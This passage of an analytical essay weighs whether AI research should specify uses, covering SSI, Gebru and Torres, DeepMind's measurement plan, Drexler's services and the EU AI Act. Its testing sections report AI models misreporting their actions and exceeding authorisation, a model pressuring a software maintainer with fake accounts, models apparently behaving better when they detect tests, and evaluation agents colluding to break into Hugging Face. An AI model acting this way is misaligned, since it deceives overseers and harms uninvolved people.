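The history also supports the critics' demand for a starting point better than their demand for a use case. A funder who insisted on a use case would have wrongly turned down GPT-3 in 2020. One who insisted on a starting point could have approved it, because by then OpenAI had a working smaller model and measurements that gave it reason to expect a bigger one would be better. In 2015 it had neither. OpenAI found its starting point by doing research, as Turing had expected, and that research cost little compared with what came afterwards. A cautious funder could have paid for it and held back the large sums until OpenAI had measured how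 performance changed with model size.

Some of what went into ChatGPT came from research with a clear use. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which has users, a market and an accepted way of scoring results. Without their work, OpenAI might have found its scaling curve much later.

People also found harmful uses that nobody had specified. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work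 with the states on industry-wide policies.

If OpenAI had released only a copywriting tool, it would have avoided most of the harms in the lawsuit, but people would also have lost the tutoring and the help with spanning trees. A general model is also harder to test for safety when nobody has specified its uses. But the harms in the lawsuit happened to members of the public, after release. They are a much stronger reason to ask more of a company before it deploys a general model than to have stopped a few researchers from training one in 2018.

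## Safe Superintelligence, a company with no interim product

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after ChatGPT had made it a consumer company. A month later he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a laboratory that he hoped would never become one. His partners were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune. A superintelligence is a machine that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, so the founders were aiming beyond AGI, and they intended to sell nothing before they built one.

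Safe Superintelligence Inc. has published little beyond its founding statement of about 200 words, which promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders wrote that product cycles would not distract their researchers, and that safety, security and progress would all be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The promise about product cycles addresses Voss's old worry that customers will take over a project. Commercial pressure threatens safety in a different way, because a company racing its rivals to release a product may be tempted to skimp on testing it.

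SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) notes that after two years SSI had released no notable models or papers, though a company with one product could still publish research or give demonstrations. Sequoia Capital, one of SSI's investors, describes the company on its website in a single sentence taken from SSI's own statement.

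SSI has therefore not told the public what it will build first or what anyone will use it for. OpenAI was just as vague when it opened, but only for about six months. An analyst named Mehta, quoted in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, doubted that even the founders were clear about their milestones.

### Sutskever reconsiders

In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever answered "Maybe" and said he still saw a lot of merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, where companies have to make difficult trade-offs to keep up with each other.

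As an example of the race's effect on research, he said that companies want a new model to score well on public tests when they release it. He thinks this leads them, without quite intending it, to train the model on problems like the ones in the tests. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, but has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. DARPA's land vehicle had suffered from much the same problem. But if a laboratory never releases anything, nobody outside can tell it that its favourite test is misleading.

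Sutskever gave two reasons why SSI might change its plan. The first was that superintelligence might take a long time; he expected a machine that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. The second was that it would be valuable for the best AI to be out in the world where people could see it.

His argument for this begins with the difficulty of imagining a powerful AI, which he thought affects most people who work on AI. He compared it to young people who discuss what it is like to be old and frail, then go back to a life in which it isn't true. He said that an essay about what AI will do is interesting, but seeing an AI do it is "incomparable", so "You've got to be showing the thing." He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety, and AI companies would become much more paranoid.

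Sutskever said that he now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", though he said only that this "may" affect SSI's plans.

Patel also argued for gradual release by saying he could not think of any kind of engineering in which people had made the product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used both, noticed the failures and corrected them.

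The argument is strong for machines whose failures people can survive and repair. An airline can ground its fleet after a crash, but it might be impossible to recall a superintelligence that got out of control. That risk is a reason to start using such systems while they are weak. SSI's original plan would have done the opposite, because the first system it released would have been its strongest.

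Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually even after a straight shot, and that the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". He described something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and is sent out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that could already do every job. Its deployment would therefore include trial and error. This reduces the disagreement but does not remove it because, as Patel pointed out, copies of such a machine could learn many jobs at once and combine what they had learned, so the gradual period might be short.

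It is also unclear how much the argument from showing applies to SSI. The public can already learn a lot about powerful systems from the ones other companies have released, so SSI's machine would add something only if it were different in kind. Sutskever believes it would be. He thinks that existing models learn from experience far less well than people do, and that SSI has promising ideas about why, which he declined to explain because companies no longer discuss such things freely. His evidence that a better method exists is that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. That is a good reason to think a better method is possible, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether SSI is making progress toward one.

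When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". Altman had told an audience much the same in 2019, though fewer people found such an answer laughable by 2025.

### Eight billion dollars

SSI has raised money in three large rounds:

| Date | New money | Valuation of the company |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | about $5 billion |
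| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | reportedly $5 billion, from Nvidia | not announced |

The date of the second round comes from Longterm Wiki, though other accounts put the round a month earlier and its valuation slightly lower. The Nvidia figure comes from press reports such as eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026).

Before the last round, Sutskever had argued that $3 billion left more for research than it seemed to, because other companies use much of their computing to serve customers and also pay sales staff and engineers who build product features. Patel objected that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides this among many projects, and that proving a new idea doesn't take the biggest computer. No experiment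 in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips.

By July 2026, Sutskever wanted more computing power. NVIDIA (2026) announced a deal to increase SSI's computing power tenfold, which it said it had made after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's research. Sutskever said that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up".

So at least one funder apparently saw a starting point. That might satisfy critics who worry only about investors' money, since a company can explain itself to its funders without telling everyone else. But Nvidia is not a neutral judge, because it makes the chips SSI will use, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that much of the $5 billion will probably come back to it in chip purchases.

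Globes also reported in August that SSI had more than 50 employees, and that some of its investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. If so, SSI was not entirely insulated from commercial pressure. One investor, Gavin Baker, said the company would release its first language model within days. Rumours described a model that keeps learning after its training ends, which would fit what Sutskever told Patel. By early December there was still no public sign of it.

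### Pricing a company with nothing to sell

The investment firm Leonis Capital tries to explain why venture capitalists, who for years preferred software companies with quick results, now fund research like this. Its report appeared in Chinese as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), or "When valuation becomes a recruiting tool". Leonis argues that most deep technology takes many years to reach customers even after the science works, but that an AI laboratory can sell a breakthrough within months, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown.

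A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can justify a high price. Suppose an investor gives a laboratory a 5 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, which would make the company worth $1 trillion. She also sees a 25 per cent chance that the research will fail but a larger company will pay $4 billion for the staff. Otherwise the company will be worthless. On average, it will be worth

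0.05 × $1,000 billion + 0.25 × $4 billion + 0.70 × $0 = $51 billion

SSI could realistically end in a sale of its staff. Meta offered to buy the company in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, Gross left to join Meta by himself. But the possibility of a staff sale adds only $1 billion to the total, and almost all of the value comes from the unlikely success.

The investor also has to wait. If she wants a return of 20 per cent a year and expects the outcome in ten years, she should divide by 1.2¹⁰, which makes the company worth about $8.2 billion today. Here is the same calculation for other chances of success and for the whole range of Sutskever's forecast, in billions of dollars:

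| Chance of success | Result in 5 years | Result in 10 years | Result in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 20.5 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 40.6 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The highest value is about 140 times the lowest, and nobody outside the laboratory has a good reason to choose one over the other. A valuation of $32 billion falls within this range, but so would almost any other price an investor wanted to justify.

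Leonis compares these laboratories with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before they have anything to sell. A new drug must pass a series of clinical trials, each with a result defined in advance, and investors revise the company's price after each one. An AI laboratory that publishes nothing has no such trials. Leonis found that investors look instead at the founders, who has agreed to join them, and how eager other investors seem. It likens the process to an auction of researchers. In an auction the most optimistic bidder sets the price, and that bidder is often too optimistic. That price can then be used to justify a higher one in the next funding round.

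The calculation also assumes that the investor's stake is never diluted, but a laboratory without revenue has to keep selling new shares. If later investors end up with half the company, her stake is worth half as much. And a successful company might not keep the trillion dollars. Sutskever told Patel that when one company makes an advance, the others scramble to produce something similar and the competition pushes prices down. Lower prices would help customers but reduce the investor's return.

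The calculation's most important omission for the wider dispute is the effect on people other than the investor. An investor can lose only what she put in, so a laboratory that closes and one whose machine does terrible damage both count as zero. The calculation also leaves out any public benefit that the company can't charge for. Investors' willingness to fund AGI research is therefore evidence that they expect to make money, not that the research should go ahead.

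### Laboratories that released something sooner

Many new AI research laboratories have no commercial product, and SSI is an extreme case. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The Economist for 29 research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial. Leonis, which evidently uses a much broader definition, counts 119 laboratories and $94.3 billion since 2024.

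Some of them have no product but do have a fairly obvious customer. Flapping Airplanes, an American company, raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion later in the year, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. It is looking for ways to train and run AI models with less data and computing power. Every large AI company already pays for both, so the buyers are easy to name, and they could measure the savings if the research works. Flapping Airplanes could answer most of a critic's questions about use even though it has nothing to sell yet.

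Thinking Machines Lab is a closer comparison with SSI. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025, and that July it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It then released Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers adapt models for their own purposes, and later its own models. The main reason for these releases seems to be the company's aim, which NVIDIA described, when announcing a partnership with it, as customizable AI and broader access to advanced models. It would be hard for the company to learn whether people can customize its AI without letting them use it.

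Thinking Machines' second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, came out in November 2026. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company first tested early versions under another name on a coding platform, to see how they handled developers' real tasks. It published a score that could be compared with other models' scores, along with a list of faults: the model was wordy, used too many forward slashes, and sometimes chose the wrong tool when it had many. At first, people could use the model only through Tinker. The company planned to let anyone download it a week later. It wanted outside testers to finish checking the model's safety first, because it could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it.

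## The proposal to build only systems with a defined task

Thinking Machines could ask outside testers to look for faults in Inkling 2 Small, but it could not tell them how people would use the model after downloading it. Some critics think no amount of testing can make up for not knowing how a system will be used. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told a Stanford audience in February 2023 that AI should consist of "well-scoped, well-defined systems" and that trying to build AGI was "an inherently unsafe practice", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023).

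Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the argument the following year in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an article in the journal First Monday. They urge researchers to stop trying to build a system that does everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. Unlike Lighthill's and Heilmeier's questions about public money, this objection applies equally to a company spending its own money.

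### What engineers know about a capacitor

The argument relies on a comparison with ordinary engineering that Gebru had used before. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that people who publish data for training AI should document it the way manufacturers document electronic components. Every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet that describes its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *DRCY* (2026), a paper about software that reviews circuit designs, lists absolute maximum ratings and recommended operating conditions among the usual contents of a datasheet.

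A capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, might have a datasheet that gives a maximum of 25 volts and a temperature range from −40 to 85 degrees Celsius. From these limits, an engineer can see that the part will work in a 12-volt hallway doorbell but not in a sensor inside a furnace. The manufacturer can also use the limits to decide what to test. It can put samples in an oven at 85 degrees, apply 25 volts and measure what happens.

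Engineers test whole circuit boards in much the same way. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Extraction and Validation* (2024) describes how the company Thales Alenia Space checks satellite boards. Before the engineer starts, the test form lists the acceptable limits for each voltage, resistance or power reading. The engineer writes in the measured value and records whether the board passed.

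Applied to AGI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. To test whether a product is safe, engineers have to know the conditions it will meet and what would count as a failure.
2. They work these out from the product's task.
3. A system that is supposed to do anything, anywhere, has no particular task.
4. Engineers therefore cannot choose tests that represent its use, and cannot tell people what not to use it for.
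5. Nobody should build a product whose safety engineers cannot test.
6. Researchers should therefore build systems with defined tasks.

Gebru and Torres write in the abstract of their article, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that people who build very large models are less likely to document their training data, or even to understand it. They therefore lack another thing that a datasheet would contain.

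The claim about representative tests is the strongest part of this, and a little statistics shows why. Suppose a company makes a tool that reads the dates on invoices. It picks 3,000 invoices at random from those its customers receive, and the tool reads every one correctly. If the tool's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

which is below 5 per cent whenever *p* is more than about 1 in 1,000. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the tool fails less often than that. But the calculation works only because the test invoices came from the same population as the ones the tool will read later.

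Before its release, a general-purpose model has no population of real uses from which to sample tests, and afterwards that population keeps changing, as it did with ChatGPT. Suppose a chatbot makes no mistakes in 3,000 test conversations. Then 2 per cent of its users start asking about drug interactions, which the tests left out, and it gets half of those answers wrong. It now fails in at least 1 per cent of conversations, ten times the upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 suggested by the test results.

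A defined task does not guarantee good tests either. Gebru and colleagues cite a study by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect for men with lighter skin but got up to 33 per cent of women with darker skin wrong. Still, the narrow task made this failure fairly easy to find, because two researchers could work out which kinds of face mattered and collect photographs of them.

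The proposal still allows machine learning. *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022) proposes datasheets for sensors that contain a learned model. Besides the usual figures, these would describe the model, its training data and how the surroundings affect its accuracy. If a sensor's only task is to detect whether somebody is in a room, its maker can report how well it does this in the dark.

Gebru and Torres also trace much of the motivation for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, through a group of seven ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The thesis has no bearing on the argument about testing, because the motives of the people who build a system don't affect how hard it is to test.

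### Six traps and a debt

Sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups made a broader case the next year. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are mainly concerned with how a field chooses its goals. They describe six "traps" that make it hard to choose well, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

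- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- **Supercharging bad science.** When a goal is vague, almost any result can seem to support it. For example, researchers have offered a model's ability to connect objects with their surroundings as evidence of imagination.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat the choice of which abilities matter as a technical one, although it depends on what they think is worth having.
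- **Goal lottery.** Luck or money decides which goals people adopt. A top score on a popular test brings prestige, even if the test predicts little about real use.
- **Generality debt.** Researchers rely on a system's flexibility to put off decisions that somebody will have to make.
- **Normalized exclusion.** The people a system will affect, and experts in other subjects, get no say in what it is for.

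*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, warned that sceptics of AGI also risk falling for the illusion of consensus by treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is.

Generality debt is the trap most relevant to whether to specify a use. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for a shortcut that saves work today but creates more later. One decision researchers put off is what they mean by "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found at least eight meanings in use, such as doing many different tasks, handling many kinds of data, and coping with situations absent from the training data.

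Generality can mean how many tasks a system can already do or how readily it can learn new ones. Imagine one machine that can do 1,000 tasks but cannot learn another, and a second that can do nothing at first but can learn any of the 1,000 in a day. Which is more general depends on the meaning, and a laboratory that never chooses one can announce progress by improving either machine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to define specific, measurable properties before arguing that generality is desirable. They also repeat Gebru and Torres's point that it is hard to test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it for any environment.

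Other decisions are about how a system will be used. Suppose a hospital wants a general model to summarise patients' notes. Somebody has to decide how often a summary may leave out an allergy, which patients' notes to test the model on, and who checks the results. A company that built a tool only for this task would have settled these questions early and chosen its training data accordingly. The developer of the general model has left them to the hospital, which cannot see the training data or retrain the model. If 500 hospitals buy the model, each will have to do this work, and some will probably skip it.

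But people often have good reasons to put off specifying a system's uses. In 2015 OpenAI had no language model, so it could not have decided how one should handle a patient's allergies. A developer that tried to settle such questions for every possible use would waste most of its effort on uses that never came up. The hospital example is a good reason to make someone settle them before the model reaches patients, but a much weaker reason not to have trained the model.

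Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more kinds of people help choose them. They would like computing power, most of which now goes to the pursuit of AGI, to be spread more evenly. They ask for less than Gebru and Torres do, because a field with many goals could still include a few laboratories that wanted to build AGI.

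The history they cite also suggests that having many goals matters more than having specific ones. Their example of a goal lottery is that the field neglected deep learning for decades while industry put its money into expert systems. But expert systems had definite tasks and paying users, while deep learning was the general method, so a funder who insisted on specific goals would probably have made the same mistake. A funder who backed several approaches might have avoided it.

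They consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They acknowledge thoughtful attempts to supply one, including the work of Adams and colleagues on the AGI roadmap, and admit that these might avoid some of the traps. But they answer that a single grand goal would still crowd out others, and that the words "intelligence" and "general" attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is hardly more specific than AGI, and OpenAI already promises something very similar in its mission statement.

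### Tests that do not need a use

Testers can check whether a general model is able to cause a particular harm without knowing what people will use it for, just as a factory can test whether a cloth burns without knowing whether it will become curtains or pyjamas. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add more safety tests and limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

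Testers did not need a list of Astra's uses for this, so Gebru and Torres go too far if they mean that a system without a task cannot be tested for safety at all. But such a test covers only the harms that somebody has thought of, and it is most reassuring when it shows that the model is incapable of them. If a model can break into computers, for example, testers still have to find out whether it will do so.

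In a test of behaviour, testers might ask a model to tidy a company's records, let it read the files but forbid it to delete any, and see what it does when deleting a file would be the quickest way to finish. Like an engineer's test, this has a set-up and a definite criterion for failure. It shows how the model behaves in that set-up, but testers have to judge how far the result applies to other situations.

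Testers can also measure how broad a model's abilities are. The most detailed recent plan for this is Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

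Their procedure has three stages:

1. Give the system many different tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that nobody can train the system on them, and an outside body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and draw the ten results as a profile.

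If a system beat 95 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent at social cognition, Burnell and colleagues would expect it to fail at some tasks that most people can do. A system that beat the typical person on all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real situations. The roadmap group listed 14 areas of ability in 2009 but had no human scores to compare a machine with.

If DeepMind's plan works, it largely answers the complaint that AGI is undefined, because a laboratory could say which profile it was aiming for and outsiders could check whether it got there. But most of the tests did not exist when DeepMind published the plan. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing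 Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the prize for executive functions with a partner.

Even familiar faculties such as memory are difficult to test. A history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet, but if testers remove that access, they are no longer testing the system that people use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, and to give the human volunteers the same tools.

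The framework is not meant to show that a system is safe. Burnell and colleagues leave out propensities, or what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do, though they consider these critical to deployment decisions. They also write that anyone who deploys a system in a particular setting must test it on the work it will do there. They therefore agree with the critics about the hospital's summaries. A doctor could not tell from a high memory score how often the model leaves out an allergy.

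### What the tests of 2026 showed

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

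Jain described a trade-off OpenAI had to weigh between GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence and the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

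This is good evidence that tests of a general model can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a product in a very competitive market, the day before its annual developer conference. However, OpenAI wrote the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result itself, and another company might have released the same model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Gebru wants developers to fix a system's scope before they build it. OpenAI was testing whether a general model would keep to a scope that the user sets for each job. A model that did so reliably would give critics much of what they want, because a hospital could tell it to summarise notes and do nothing else. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to keep to the scope it was given, so for now the critics have reason not to rely on it.

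Results from outside testers are harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) results suggesting that the model's answers were a poor guide to its actions. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, but telling it that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often.

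Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when they recognise a test, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Electronics engineers do not face this problem, because a capacitor does not hold its charge better when it is being measured. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, which researchers exposed by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Diesel cars have a well-defined task, so defining the task does not always solve the problem. But Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, whereas a language model can notice that a scenario looks artificial without being programmed to do so.

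Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out simulated attacks on the software supply chain without permission. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra was less likely overall than one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Both may be right, since a model can improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. A buyer would need to know which situations the model would be used in, and nobody can predict that for a general-purpose model.

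Even testing can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to improve isolation and monitoring. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. The incident therefore supports restricting what researchers build as well as what companies sell, as Gebru and Torres want.

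### Drexler's services

Giving up general systems would be a small loss if systems with defined tasks could do the same work. AlphaFold shows how much one such system can do, but there are a great many tasks, and each would need its own system.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to do this called comprehensive AI services. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published his proposal in 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence*. A service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, delivers the result and stops. Some services would translate documents or design circuits, and others would help to develop new services. Suppose a fishing port wants a program whose only task is to estimate the weight of a catch from photographs. One service would turn the request into a specification, another would collect pictures,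 another would train a model, and another would test it to measure its error rate before people approved it.

Drexler thought the collection of services could do anything that people expect of AGI, including learning new tasks, without containing any single agent that pursues long-term goals. He objected that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. A medical student can learn surgery but cannot yet perform it, while a machine might perform it perfectly without ever learning anything else. Learning and competence go together in people, but in Drexler's scheme the learning happens where services are developed, and customers receive only the competence. He also thought that automating AI research could make progress extremely fast without any AGI agent.

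This approach comes closest to reconciling the two sides. It has the breadth that advocates of AGI want, and each product has the defined task that critics want. But the services that develop other services have to understand requests from fishing ports, hospitals and anyone else, so nobody can list their uses. They amount to a general system that makes narrow ones. Gebru and Torres's testing problem would then apply to these services instead of their products. That might still be an improvement, because people can inspect a product before using it.

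### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, replied to Drexler in an online post, *Comments on CAIS* (2019), and returned to the subject in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He doubted that people would keep deciding what the services should do next. If services could do everything else, he argued, the people making those decisions would slow everything down, and companies would have a strong incentive to build an agent to replace them.

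Ngo also thought some jobs are hard to train a machine for directly. A chief executive's decision may take years to succeed or fail, and there have been too few chief executives to supply millions of examples. He thought developers would do better to train a system on tasks with plenty of data and hope its skills carried over, just as humans evolved in small hunter-gatherer groups and later proved able to run companies. He pointed to OpenAI's early language models, which had learned to predict text and could then do tasks they had not been trained for.

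Events since then have supported Ngo's view of how developers would get wide-ranging ability. One general model now does work that Drexler might have given to dozens of services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and leading results in software engineering, science, professional work and computer use. The best general model did acceptable work on about two in five freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Many uses of a general model, such as writing a polite letter in Portuguese about a broken boiler, are too small for anyone to specify and test a separate product.

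The same announcement gives Astra a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting weaknesses in software. A service that only writes letters, such as a letter about a boiler, would not need that ability. The best remaining argument for defined tasks may be that a builder of narrow systems can leave out dangerous abilities, whereas a company that sells a general model has to either train it not to use them or filter the requests. Leaving out this ability would be harder for a programming service, because a program that is good at repairing weaknesses in software has to be able to find them.

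Some of what Drexler described has also happened. People mostly use general models for bounded jobs, and developers often divide a large project among many agents. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face also had a bounded job, which was to complete an evaluation. Limiting a system's task does not ensure that it will use limited means, and Drexler's scheme is safe only to the extent that the means are limited too.

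### Suleyman's domain-focused systems

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the head of Microsoft's AI division, made a related proposal in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he rejected the idea of an unlimited, highly independent system. He wanted very capable systems that work on particular problems within limits that people set. His main examples were a personal companion, medicine and clean energy.

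The companion fits badly with the rest of the proposal. Suleyman wanted it to help people learn, work and manage their lives, which covers most of what they already use ChatGPT for. If a company can call that a domain, the restriction excludes very little. "Clean energy" is also too broad to be a use case, though it includes several, such as designing a better battery.

Medicine is a much better example, because Microsoft had built a system. Harsha Nori and colleagues described it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which a doctor or a program starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. Experienced doctors got about 20 per cent right, though they had to work without colleagues, books or search engines. Microsoft's system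 got 85.5 per cent right in its most accurate configuration.

That system has a task, users and a score, so a hospital could test it on its own past patients before relying on it. But Microsoft's researchers built it with a general-purpose language model, writing instructions that made the model play a panel of doctors with different roles, such as suggesting diagnoses or questioning the cost of a test. They tried this with models from several companies and got the best results from o3, which OpenAI sold for everything from programming to holiday planning. Even without the panel, o3 scored nearly 79 per cent.

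## The EU AI Act and systems without an intended purpose

Microsoft's diagnostic system has a task that a regulator could examine, but the o3 model inside it does not. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law on artificial intelligence in April 2021, it had thought carefully about systems with a specific task but hardly at all about models without one. The law also needed approval from the Council of national ministers and the elected Parliament, which spent much of the next three years deciding what to do about such models.

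### Sorting systems by purpose

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by what their providers meant them to do. A provider is the company or other body that develops a system and puts it on the market. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed a system as high-risk if its purpose was on a list that included ranking job applicants, marking exams and judging whether people could repay a loan, or if it was a safety component in a product such as a lift. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to check its training data, test its accuracy, document how it worked and arrange for people to oversee it. Providers of most other systems would have few or no new duties.

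Much therefore depended on a system's intended purpose. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) quotes the Act's definition, "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. An inspector can look for it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The idea comes from product safety law, where it works well. A manufacturer states that a toy is for children over three, and testers check whether it is safe for them. An intended purpose is close to a use case, and Gebru and Torres reason in much the same way when they argue for systems with defined tasks.

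GPT-3 did not fit this scheme. OpenAI had been offering access to it for ten months when the Commission published its proposal. A personnel manager could paste in job applications and ask which looked best, but OpenAI did not sell the model for that or any other particular purpose. Lawmakers could treat the model as exempt because it had no dangerous purpose, or as high-risk because it could serve every dangerous purpose on the list, and the Council tried both approaches.

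### Before and after ChatGPT

In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed an exemption for general-purpose systems. Selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the law, and a company that turned one into a hiring tool would take on the duties instead of the original provider. The governments that chaired the negotiations the following year preferred stricter rules. Under the position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, a general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk purpose had to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would later adapt for such systems. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

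OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to influence the text. A company whose chatbot has millions of users always has reason to expect that some of them will ask it to rank job applicants, so almost no chatbot would have qualified for the exception under a strict reading. A looser reading would have let any company avoid the rules with one sentence in its instructions.

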